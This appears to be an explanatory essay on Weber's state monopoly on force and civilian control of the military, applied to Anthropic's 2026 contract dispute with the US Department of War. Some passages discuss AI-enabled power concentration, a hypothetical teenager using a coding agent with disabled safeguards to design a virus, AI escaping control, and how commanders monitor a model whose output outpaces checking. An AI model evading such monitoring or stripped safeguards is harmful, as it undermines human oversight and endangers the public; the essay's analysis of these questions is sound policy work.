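# The state monopoly on legitimate force and frontier AI developers

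## The state monopoly on force, and the 2026 dispute that put it to AI firms

The state monopoly on legitimate force is the principle that within a country's borders only the state may use physical force or authorize others to use it. The German sociologist Max Weber made this the defining mark of the modern state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Political scientists, sociologists and legal theorists still widely accept his definition, according to Andreas Anter in *Max Weber's Theory of the Modern State* (2014). Democracies add a second principle, civilian control, under which elected civilians direct the armed forces. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, got into a dispute over contract terms with the US Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025). The dispute led people to ask whether either principle applies to a private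 firm that builds AI.

The concrete question is whether a company may own something that could defeat an army. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson approached this question by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He argued that if a private company had developed the bomb and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson accepted the comparison and reasoned that if AI matters that much, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. He granted that the models of the time were obviously not yet that powerful. His argument was about where the technology was heading, so a reader who doubts that AI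 will become that powerful can accept his point about the bomb and still reject his conclusion about Anthropic.

### What Weber's definition contains

In a lecture at Munich University around the time of the German revolution of 1918, Weber defined a state as a community of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. He defined the state by its use of force rather than by its purpose because he thought political associations had at some point taken on almost every task, and no task had always belonged to them alone. He added that force is neither the state's normal means nor its only one.

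The *community* is the whole political association, rulers and ruled together, and membership is compulsory. The *territory* is an easily overlooked limit, since Weber was defining who holds the right to use force inside the borders. His definition covers who may use force in Ohio, but not who should decide on a war overseas, and arguments about military AI are very often about the second kind of case. Weber's definition isn't enough to settle those arguments, which is one reason civilian control comes into the debate.

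The word *successfully* makes the definition a factual test. A government that proclaims a monopoly while a militia taxes and polices half the country has only claimed one. Success also comes in degrees, and Weber remarked that states in some countries had concentrated power more successfully than in others. Ordinary crime does not break the monopoly, because hardly anyone thinks a robber has a right to use force. A rival would break it if people came to accept its force as rightful without the state's permission, or if the state could not stop it. A company that could defeat an army but never tries is a harder case. It has not used force or disputed the state's claim, yet that claim now holds only as long as the company goes along with it. The closest figure in Weber's lecture is the feudal vassal who brought his own arms to his lord's wars.

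Weber used *legitimate* to mean "considered to be legitimate". People may accept a ruler because of long tradition, the leader's personal gifts (charisma), or a belief in the legality of the rules under which he holds office. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), published after his death, Weber wrote that for a sociologist, legitimacy is only the probability that enough people will hold the appropriate attitudes and act accordingly. His classification does not change if some subjects fake their loyalty or submit because they are helpless, so long as people to a significant degree treat the claim to rule as valid.

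So Weber describes states and does not justify them. He noted that the leaders whom the 1918 revolution had just brought to power derived their legitimacy from the will of the governed, "no matter with what right". He also gave the state no set purpose, as Anter points out, so his definition offers no standard by which a state could fail at its job and lose its claim. Weber's account alone therefore cannot establish that a company ought to hand anything over. In his terms, the statement that a firm has broken the monopoly is a factual claim about power and what people accept. That obligation would need a separate moral argument for having a monopoly on force, and such arguments usually place conditions on the state too.

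*Monopoly* is probably the most misleading word in Weber's definition. He explained that in his own day other institutions and individuals had the right to use force "only to the extent to which the state permits it". The law lets a householder fight off a burglar, for example, and may let an armed guard at a bank use force too. The state's monopoly is therefore on authorising force, and others may use a good deal of force themselves. A country could hand much of its policing to licensed companies and still count as a state for Weber, provided that people regarded the licence as the source of those companies' right to use force. For AI, this means that private ownership of something dangerous does not in itself breach the monopoly. The test is whether the state has permitted it and could enforce a decision to withdraw that permission.

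### How private holders lost the means of war

In the same lecture, Weber explained how the monopoly came about. He argued that organised rule needs both obedient people and control of the material goods that violence requires, and he sorted states by who owns those goods. Under feudalism, the ruler's subordinates owned them. A vassal paid for the courts and administration of his district and supplied his own equipment and provisions for war, as did his sub-vassals. His lord had little hold on him except personal loyalty and the fact that the vassal's title to his land and his social honour came from the lord. Other rulers owned the goods themselves and made their armies dependent on them by supplying food from their own granaries and weapons from their own armouries.

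In Weber's account, the modern state began when princes started to replace the feudal arrangement. They expropriated the "private" holders of power beside them, who owned the means of war, administration and finance in their own right. Weber thought this exactly paralleled the growth of capitalism, in which large enterprises gradually expropriated independent producers. By the end, no official personally owned the money he paid out, or the "buildings, stores, tools, and war machines he controls". Weber called this separation of officials from the tools of their work essential to the concept of the state.

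An AI company that owns equipment the army has come to depend on partly resembles the vassals in Weber's history, whom states eventually dispossessed. But a vassal also held public power. He ran the courts of his district and took his own followers to war. Weber describes the separation of officials from the tools of their office, and an arms manufacturer is not an official. He does not claim that the state must also make its own weapons. In the same passage, he declines to take a stand on whether the revolution's leaders could rightfully go on to expropriate capitalist enterprises, and he remarks that running such enterprises follows quite different laws from political administration.

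Readers can draw only so much from these pages, because Weber planned a sociology of the state but never wrote it. As Anter notes, Weber's remarks on the subject are scattered through his work and seldom run beyond a few sentences.

### Five activities that "control" can mean

People who argue about AI firms and the state monopoly on force tend to conflate five activities: using force, authorising it, possessing the means of it, producing those means, and setting the terms on which others get them. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, illustrated this at a meeting with Amodei in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*, he told Amodei that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes the government buys from it, and that the same should apply to Claude.

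When a fighter pilot fires a missile, she uses force, and she may do so because a chain of command that runs up to the president has authorised it. The air force possesses the aircraft, keeps it in its own hangar and decides who flies it. The manufacturer produced the aircraft and, in negotiating the sale, helped to set the price, the delivery date, who may carry out repairs and, at least in principle, what the buyer may do with it.

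Weber's clause on permission to use force covers the pilot and her commanders. The princes took possession of the means of force from their vassals. Production is different, since private companies build American warplanes and hardly anyone thinks Boeing breaks the state's monopoly by owning a factory. People would think differently if Boeing kept a squadron of armed fighters with pilots on its own payroll, even before the fighters were used.

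Weber's distinction between influence and authority fits disputes over terms of supply well. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he considered a business whose monopoly position lets it "dictate" terms to its trading partners, and he declined to call that authority. He classed it with other influence that comes from superiority, such as skill in discussion. In his example, a big bank that can push other banks into a cartel would begin to have authority over them only if its managers could issue orders, expect the other banks to obey whatever the orders contained, and supervise the result. He admitted that the transition is gradual, with many steps between mere debt and debt slavery. By that test, an aircraft maker that will not sell for a certain purpose has influence over the air force but no authority over it. A maker that could ground the aircraft by remote signal in the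 middle of a mission would be much closer to having authority.

The five activities are harder to keep apart with an AI model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. The company that trains a model therefore possesses it from the moment training ends. Boeing gives up an aircraft when it sells it to the air force, but an AI company that sells the air force access to a model keeps the weights and can still use the model for its own purposes. Whatever force the comparison with vassals has comes from this combination of production and possession in one firm.

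An AI company can also build a limit into its product, whereas a clause in an aircraft contract leaves the aircraft able to do what the clause forbids. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, describes how Anthropic does this. The company trains the public version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and stop activity it considers harmful, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. The version for national security customers has different safeguards and a looser policy.

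It is also hard to know what the terms of an AI contract cover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that AI, unlike a gun or a jet engine, keeps acquiring new uses on the battlefield. The parties are therefore agreeing on uses that nobody has thought of yet, which makes a blanket permission more valuable to the buyer and gives a cautious seller more reason to withhold permission for some uses.

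### Civilian control, and two more terms

Civilian control is the doctrine that elected and legally accountable civilians decide when and how the armed forces use force. It concerns who directs force within the state, so a military dictatorship can have a complete monopoly on force without civilian control.

The two principles lead to different complaints about an AI company, which Thompson distinguished in Stratechery. He quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson thought this a good argument but called his own "much more basic and brutal". He argued that the United States will not tolerate an independent power structure that seeks to escape its control, whatever one believes about democracy. Luckey's complaint could apply to a firm that set conditions on a product the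 military relied on, even if the firm had no dangerous capability of its own, while Thompson's could apply to a firm that had never sold the military anything.

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The American examples most relevant here are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon awarded each of them a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

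A *decisive military capability* is one that would let its holder defeat or defy a state's armed forces. Defying them takes less than defeating them. North Korea could hardly conquer the United States, but in Thompson's example, its nuclear weapons are why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. The term describes what a holder could do, regardless of its intentions. Whether any AI company has such a capability, or is close to one, is a separate factual question.

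### The events of January to March 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, in a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The clause would let the military use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to lawful uses except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

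On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop both. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that if the company refused, he would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts.

Amodei refused on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

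The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain-risk designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Such a designation lets a department exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei interprets it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department.

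## The view that decisive AI capability makes a firm a rival to the state

Some commentators on the dispute thought the contract terms were a side issue. What mattered to them was that Anthropic and its competitors may be building something that could overpower a government. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state must be able to overpower any rival on its territory.
2. Frontier AI will eventually give its holder a decisive military capability.
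3. A private firm with that capability is therefore a rival that the state cannot tolerate, whatever the firm intends to do with it.
4. So the firm must be subordinate to the state.

The view's best-known proponents mean different things by "must" and "cannot". Thompson means that the state will act against such a firm. The economics blogger Noah Smith means that a state which failed to act would stop working as a state. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, means that no company should have so much power.

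### What the proponents mean by "must"

Thompson opened his Stratechery essay with international law, which he called fake because nobody can enforce it. He argued that only states matter, and that they matter for their ability to coerce others. He then applied this reasoning inside the United States, arguing that either Anthropic accepts "a subservient position" and leaves decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. In an interview on the technology talk show TBPN, he added that he ultimately pays his taxes because someone with a gun would otherwise come to his house.

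Thompson applies the same reasoning to China. He thinks China's best move may be to bomb TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips, if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects and the United States cuts off China's access to those chips. China would be acting because it was losing a contest with another state, and the example doesn't involve a monopoly on force. Thompson is describing a balance of power, which doesn't depend on legitimacy as Weber's definition of the state does.

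Smith's argument is closer to Weber's. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, also from March 2026, he endorsed Thompson's argument, reasoning that a state can no longer make laws, defend the country or keep the public safe if a private militia can defeat it. An American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. A single nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop the bomb's owner from destroying a city. Smith concluded that a company demanding full control of frontier AI is in effect demanding the right to own nuclear weapons. If Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each had one, their chiefs would be warlords.

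The tank example is slightly inaccurate. Federal law lets a private owner register a working tank gun as a "destructive device" if the government approves. That still fits Weber's definition, since the state decides whether to give permission.

Smith's claim about how states work is also a little too strong. In most countries the army could overthrow the civilian government, but the government still passes laws because it has good reason to expect the army to obey. So a state can tolerate an organization strong enough to defeat it, provided it can rely on that organization to obey. This correction arguably helps Smith, because it leads to the conclusion that the firm must be subordinate, but the argument then depends heavily on what "subordinate" means.

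Cotra (2026) states the moral claim in one sentence of *Could a company overpower nations?*: "Private companies should not have the power of nation states." She was considering a company that uses AI to speed up its own research and pulls far ahead of everyone else, and she objected that nobody could hold it to account. If a government willingly let a friendly company become its equal, Thompson's prediction would be wrong about that government and Smith would say it was no longer a government, but Cotra's objection would still apply in full.

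### Support from the right and the left

Leavy (2026) made this prediction before Thompson did, in an UnHerd article published the day before Trump's order against Anthropic. He compared AI companies to privateers, the captains whom kings licensed to plunder enemy ships, and wrote that a company that broke with the state became "a pirate ship to be scuttled". He expected even the licence to be temporary, since states eventually built their own navies. He did not welcome this, and thought it meant that an empire was replacing a republic.

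Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. At an investors' summit in March, he warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also "screw[ed] the military", it would lead to nationalization. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the left and the right agree only on taking over his industry. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Elon Musk replied "Good point". Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that building human-level AI might be better as a government project, though he thought that unlikely on the current path.

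Karp's statements are useful evidence that people in the industry expect the state to step in. They are weaker evidence for the reason Thompson and Smith give, because he warned about angry voters, not armies. He also had a commercial interest, since, as Gioino points out, Palantir's own platform relied on models such as Claude. His reasons have also changed. In June he predicted that full nationalization would become the left's mainstream position within two years, according to *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (Constantin, 2026). By September, NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* reports, he was arguing that a company that builds something able to destroy a tenth of the world faces unlimited legal liability, and that its only way out may be to ask the government to take it over.

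The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the case from the left. In the subtitle of his October column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be left to hold. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2 November 2026), he called the issue "a sovereignty question". He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them.

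Ackerman and Thompson agree that power on this scale cannot stay private, but Thompson worries about a company that resists the military, while Ackerman worries about an industry that is "embedding itself within the Security State". If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, that would have reassured Thompson and presumably alarmed Ackerman further.

Like Thompson, Ackerman relies on what people inside the companies say. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. But a company whose AI has escaped everyone's control would be another victim rather than a rival power. Smith is more careful here, because his emperor scenario assumes that the superintelligence does not become fully autonomous. Ackerman also allows that the companies may simply be committing fraud, in which case there would be no weapon to seize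 and he would need another ground for confiscation.

The case for a government stake in AI companies can also rest on other grounds. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, because humanity's collective work went into building AI. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the proposal, says that "The right calls it national security. The left calls it democracy." Either way, in its account, Washington ends up with shares, board seats and vetoes. That is a fair point about remedies, but the two justifications have to be judged separately, since Sanders's argument would be no stronger or weaker if AI had no military value.

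### Whether a prediction can justify anything

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accused Thompson of going from describing how powerful actors behave to saying that everyone should accept it. A mugging in a bad neighbourhood may be predictable, but the mugger is still in the wrong.

Thompson had already told TBPN that his essay was not normative and that he wished he had said so. By "intolerable" he meant intolerable "to those with power", not to himself. He thought the supply-chain-risk designation was probably too broad, and he wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance.

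I think that settles what he meant, though the essay itself is less neutral than he remembered.

He wrote there that if anyone has to wield such power, he would rather it were the US government than Amodei, and that cheering on an unelected executive leads towards despotism. Those are moral judgements based on the value of elections, and the fact that the government has more guns does not support them.

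Thompson mostly offers his prediction as prudent advice that a company in Anthropic's position should take the state's likely reaction into account. How good the advice is depends on how likely the prediction is to come true. Wiblin, recording on 25 March, thought Anthropic would probably win a preliminary injunction, and a federal court granted one that month. In September Amodei was still chief executive, and NDTV described the company as reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of $1 trillion or more. These events suggest that defying the government in February 2026 was less dangerous for Anthropic than Thompson's two options implied, though they don't refute him, because he set no date and had much stronger AI in mind.

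Wiblin also doubted that the prediction explains what the government did. If officials had believed that companies were building private nuclear weapons, he argued, they would have acted on the whole industry, proposed legislation and worried about designs leaking to China. Instead they punished one company over its contract terms. OpenAI and xAI had offered the Pentagon looser terms, but that would not make them safer holders of such a weapon. Wiblin has called for more government oversight of AI for years and said he partly agreed with Thompson's general argument, but he thought it did not fit this case.

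### How much the nuclear comparison can carry

Amodei made his remark about North Korea at Davos in January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In that context, he was comparing two sales to argue that it is foolish to hand an adversary something it could use against you. Someone who says that giving a drunk his car keys is like giving him a loaded gun is not proposing to regulate cars as firearms. Amodei was also talking about chips, and he was not discussing who should own an AI model at home.

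Thompson's use of the nuclear comparison works better as a challenge to Amodei's consistency than as evidence for Amodei's forecast. Amodei can hardly liken AI to nuclear weapons when he wants export controls and then treat it as ordinary software when the government wants access. Thompson told TBPN that Amodei had drawn the comparison repeatedly. But an inconsistency in Amodei's position would not make his forecast true. Thompson also writes in the same essay that he does not trust Amodei's judgement on national security or AI security, so it is odd for him to rely on Amodei for his most important premise.

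The government does not seem to have believed the comparison between selling H200 chips and selling warheads to North Korea either. Trump approved the chip sales that January with a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume, according to Leavy, and no president would allow warhead sales on those terms.

Thompson himself described two ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Fissile material is physical, so governments can track and intercept it, while model weights are software. The bomb also began as a government programme, whereas AI began in private companies because of what it costs. He told TBPN that the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, which only pays if companies sell to everyone. He compared this to the early days of Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce would sell chips to the government but not design them for it, because its orders were too small. Both differences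 make a state monopoly harder to keep than the analogy suggests. A government that destroyed its leading AI company might also be unable to afford a replacement.

Thompson's own position also contains a tension. He argues that AI cannot stay with a few responsible stewards, because too many people have an incentive to build rival models, and that the best defence against AI is more AI. If he is right, a single company is unlikely to hold a decisive military capability for long, since its competitors and the state would have something similar. He would presumably reply that the danger arises only if closed systems win out, and he does say that their owners would then have unimaginable power. The argument therefore depends on a forecast about concentration as well as one about capability. Cotra forecasts that a small lead will turn into a very large one, but Thompson mostly argues against such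 concentration.

### What follows while the models are still too weak

Since Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military, his argument can support action today only as prevention. The case for prevention is serious, because a state that waits until a company can defeat it will act too late. Smith expects governments to try to take control as soon as frontier AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

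Governments may also get little warning. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will run first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Officials who monitor only products on sale would not see these systems while they are used internally. The paper suggests that a company using AI to speed up its own AI research could accumulate power without outsiders detecting it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

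If hidden capability is the danger, the sensible precautions would reveal it or limit who can use it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell government agencies what their internal systems can do and set rules on which employees may use them. These measures would apply to every leading developer, including those that had never sold anything to the Pentagon. They add that many of their concerns would remain if the companies merged with a government project, so a change of owner would not remove the danger.

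### From "must not defeat the state" to "must accept its terms"

The step from a firm's power to its contracts is, in my view the weakest in the argument.

An AI company that signed an "any lawful use" term would have done everything the Pentagon asked. It would still be a potential rival to the state if it kept the weights of a model that could defeat an army, because the term does not affect the company's own copy. A bootmaker that refused to sell the army boots would defy the Pentagon without threatening anyone.

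Thompson could answer that a refusal reveals an attitude. He called a power structure intolerable if it was "expressly seeking to assert independence from U.S. control", which goes beyond merely having decisive AI capability. By June he had gone further. In an article that Reece (2026) quotes, he concluded that Anthropic's leadership "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone". He inferred this from his belief that the company thinks only it should develop leading AI.

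The February dispute offers little support for such a strong inference about motive. Amodei had accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and he declined to supply Claude for two uses. Thompson himself wrote that one could see the stand-off as ending the way it should, with the military dropping Claude and using an alternative. If the military can switch suppliers, the company cannot impose its terms on it.

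For Smith, a company's attitude should not matter, just as the law bars private ownership of nuclear bombs whatever the owner's attitude. His argument applies equally to OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which did not. Thompson's version fits the government's decision to single out the company that refused, but does not justify it. Smith's version offers a justification that covers the whole industry.

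In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel reject the common picture of states and AI companies as opponents in a zero-sum fight. They propose a framework in which each can either strengthen or erode the other's power. A military that plans operations with Claude, for example, gains from Anthropic's success. This counts against treating every gain in a company's power as the state's loss, but it does not answer Smith, since a useful ally can still become too strong.

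### Smith's separate argument about arming the public

Halfway through his essay, Smith turns to attacks by individuals. He imagines Eric, a teenager rejected by a classmate, who gets hold of a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with its safeguards disabled. Eric has it design a lethal virus with a long incubation period and find a laboratory that will post him a sample. Smith thinks something like this could be possible within one to three years, and he considers an attack by some individual using an AI agent extremely likely. He asks why the law does not treat such agents like guns or tanks. He suspects the real reason is that nobody has yet used one as a weapon, though he also considers whether society tolerates them because they are so useful, as it does cars, which can also kill crowds.

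Smith's worry that AI could arm a teenager like Eric is about an AI company's customers, and it is separate from his fear that the company itself could rival the state. Eric is no more a rival to the state in Weber's sense than an ordinary robber is, and Smith says the worry stands even if AI never becomes able to overpower the US military. A company that kept a superintelligence to itself would still be the rival Smith fears, though it would arm no teenagers. Nationalizing the company would end the rivalry, but if it then sold agents without safeguards to everyone, it would arm teenagers like Eric across the country.

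The remedies can conflict. Someone who fears the company will want to reduce its control over its models, and Thompson favours open-source AI partly for that reason. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, which is what Eric needs. Smith notes in Noahpinion that the guardrails AI companies build into their own products are almost the only protection against people like Eric.

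## The view that elected officials must decide how military AI is used

Palmer Luckey objects to Anthropic's terms because he thinks a company, which nobody elected, should not decide what the armed forces may do with a product they have bought. His objection would apply even if AI never became much more powerful. It draws on the doctrine of civilian control, which scholars developed with generals in mind, and extending it to suppliers takes some argument.

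### Civilian control in its own texts

In *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, the historian Richard Kohn (1997) defined civilian control as having officials outside the professional armed forces make or approve every government decision about national security. In a democracy, voters elect those officials or the people who appoint them. In principle, civilian control covers everything from going to war to punishing a sentry who falls asleep. Officers choose tactics only because civilians have left tactics to them, because doing so is convenient, traditional or more effective.

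Kohn supports civilian control because "The purpose of the military is to defend society, not to define it." He argues that officers are bound to focus on order and security, so if they ruled, everything else a nation wants would come second. In his view, democracy requires civilian control, though undemocratic countries can have it too. He treats civilian control as a matter of degree, which can be judged by comparing how much civilians and officers influence decisions about war and defence.

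Kohn was concerned about the armed forces, and his definition of civilian control does not mention suppliers. Applying civilian control to AI firms therefore relies more on his reason for it than on his definition. He wants the popular will to set a nation's purposes, rather than the choices of military leaders, and it is hard to see why the choices of a software company's managers would be better.

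In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked how civilians could control officers without making them worse at their job. He recommended "objective control", in which civilians set policy and give officers wide autonomy over operations and tactics, and officers stay out of politics in return. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain 2020) explains that Huntington trusted the officers' professional ethic to make this work. An officer should tell the government what the military needs, advise on the options, and then carry out the decision even if it "runs violently counter to his military judgment". Huntington wrote that such officers will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state" (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*). Under the alternative, "subjective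 control", civilian groups maximize their own power over the military and override the autonomy that professional officers need, which Huntington expected to lead to defeats.

Kohn noticed a paradox here, since giving officers more autonomy leaves civilians with less actual control. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University reprints in a reader for senior officers, he and the political scientist Peter Feaver write that officers learn Huntington's division of labour as the normal theory, while civilian leaders recognize no fixed line between civilian and military matters and decide at the time where to draw it.

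Feaver described the underlying problem in 1996. A country wants armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what civilians authorize. Forces that can defeat an enemy can also turn on their own country, most obviously in a coup. Feaver also worried about a military that drains society of resources, drags it into wars it does not want, or resists direction. A government could protect itself from its army by depriving it of resources, but then lose the next war. In the retrospective article *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver still treats this problem as the central concern of the field.

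The doctrine's most demanding idea is that civilians have "a right to be wrong". Feaver and Kohn call members of the military agents whose ultimate principal is the electorate. Elected politicians have authority over them because voters can choose and remove politicians, not because politicians are wiser. Looking back over thirty years, Feaver called this the main norm for democracies and acknowledged that it strains military professionalism.

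Under this norm, an officer cannot excuse disobeying his superiors by saying they were making a mistake. If the norm bound Anthropic in the same way, it would not matter whether the company was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the right to make a wrong decision does not obviously include a right to anyone's help in carrying it out. An engineering firm may turn down a job building a badly placed bridge, for example, even if the mayor had every right to approve it.

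### What Luckey, Blanche and the Department claim

In a post that Stratechery quotes, Luckey asked: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He then criticized the wording of the limits. If defensive uses of autonomous weapons are exempt, someone must decide whether the exemption covers defending an asset during an offensive action, and whether a carrier group is acting defensively when it is stationed off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Luckey wants people whom voters can remove to decide such cases. He wrote that the alternative is "outsourcing the real levers of power to billionaires and corpos".

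Luckey is right that vague limits give power to whoever interprets them, but "any lawful use" also needs interpreting, and the government's lawyers would do it. Thompson, who agreed with Luckey, said that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, can be "aggressive and creative" in interpreting what surveillance the law allows. Voters can remove the president those lawyers serve, but they can hardly judge an interpretation that is kept secret.

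Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, responded in April to an appeals court's refusal to suspend the supply-chain-risk designation. According to Fox News (2026), he wrote that operational control belongs "to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". He also said that Anthropic must let the military use Claude without restrictions "if its technology is integrated into our sensitive systems". Read literally, that condition limits his demand to companies that want their products inside the military's systems and places no obligation on companies that stay out.

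The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By its own account, the Department did not want to do what the limits forbade, but it objected to a company setting them. The doctrine explains this objection. Under it, a general who promises to obey only the orders he agrees with is insubordinate even if he happens to agree with all of them.

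An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) presented the Ford Motor Company as the ideal military supplier. Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War without asking to review target lists.

Anthropic says it has never asked to make military decisions. "Anthropic understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions," Amodei wrote on 26 February, adding that the company had never objected to particular operations. On 5 March he said that no private company should "be involved in operational decision-making—that is the role of the military", and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

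One report casts some doubt on this. Semafor, which Stratechery quotes, reported that an Anthropic official discussed the US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with an executive at Palantir, whose platform the military used to access Claude. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. A supplier that chooses between missions would be much closer to what Blanche fears than one with two standing exceptions, but the evidence that Anthropic did this is one executive's impression of a conversation.

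Amodei's distinction also fits poorly with the doctrine. Huntington would leave operational decisions to officers and reserve for civilian government the high-level question of what kinds of force a country should use. Amodei therefore gave up any say in the decisions civilians usually delegate, but kept one in those they are supposed to make themselves. He could fairly answer that he was only deciding what Anthropic sells, and that the Department could adopt any policy using someone else's software. A limit that both sides know in advance also interferes less than a supplier commenting on each mission as it happens.

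### Why the argument needs no superweapon

A small firm might sell the army a program that matches faces in camera footage to photographs, under a contract that forbids using it at protests in the United States. Nobody could overthrow a government with this program, but Luckey's question would still apply, because a private firm would be restricting what elected officials can do with a military tool. His post mentions surveillance systems as well as autonomous weapons. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* also describes the Anthropic dispute as being about bureaucratic uses of AI, in wars abroad and perhaps against the state's own people, rather than about Claude running a robot army.

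This makes Luckey's argument a better fit for the Trump administration than Thompson's. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the administration in 2025, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* (2026) that it believed AI capabilities had begun to plateau around GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025. An official who believed this could not reasonably describe Anthropic as a future rival to the US military, but could still object to a clause in its contract.

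The argument also applies to suppliers nobody considers rivals to the state. Ball's examples of ordinary contract limits include bans on the military using telecommunications equipment, such as Elon Musk's Starlink, in certain countries. If every such limit violates civilian control, the Pentagon has long been violating it by agreeing to these contracts.

### Feaver's model with the supplier as the agent

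In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver borrowed a model from economics in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different, as when a homeowner hires a builder. Civilians and officers usually both want the country to be safe but disagree about how to achieve this. Feaver calls doing the job as the principal wants "working" and anything less "shirking". Shirking therefore includes active resistance, such as a general leaking a plan to stop it. Feaver argues that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. In the simplest version of the model, an agent shirks when the gain is greater than the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

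If Anthropic is the agent, the Department of War is the principal. The Department is in turn an agent of the president and Congress, who answer to the voters. The Department can monitor the company by testing a model before accepting it, auditing the company's work and logging how the model performs. It can sanction the company by withholding payment, cancelling the contract or buying from someone else. The company has the agent's usual advantage in information, since it knows far more than the Department about how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail.

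It is hard to call Anthropic a shirker under this model. Feaver, as quoted by Blankshain, wants the agent to do what it has contracted to do, in the way the principal asked, with diligence and skill. Anthropic's contract contained both limits, and Ball writes that the Trump administration had the chance to review them when it expanded the deal in July 2025, and accepted them. Declining to sign a looser contract does not breach the existing one. But Feaver also wants the agent to reinforce the principal's superior role in making decisions and "drawing the lines of any delegation". A supplier that limits what its customer may do draws one of those lines itself, which is roughly what the Department objects to.

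Feaver's model also helps to explain why officials chose the designation, a harsher sanction than cancelling the contract. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than its Pentagon contract was worth, by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Losing the contract was therefore unlikely to change the company's position. But the model doesn't justify the designation, because its punishments are meant to stop an agent from cheating while it stays in the job, and Anthropic was openly prepared to lose the job.

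### Feaver's model with the AI model as the agent

When Claude itself does military work, the principal is the commander who gives it a task, acting under a chain of command headed by the president. The commander's staff can monitor Claude by reading logs of what it did, requiring a person to approve its recommendations, and testing it on invented scenarios. Monitoring is difficult because Claude can produce work faster than people can check it.

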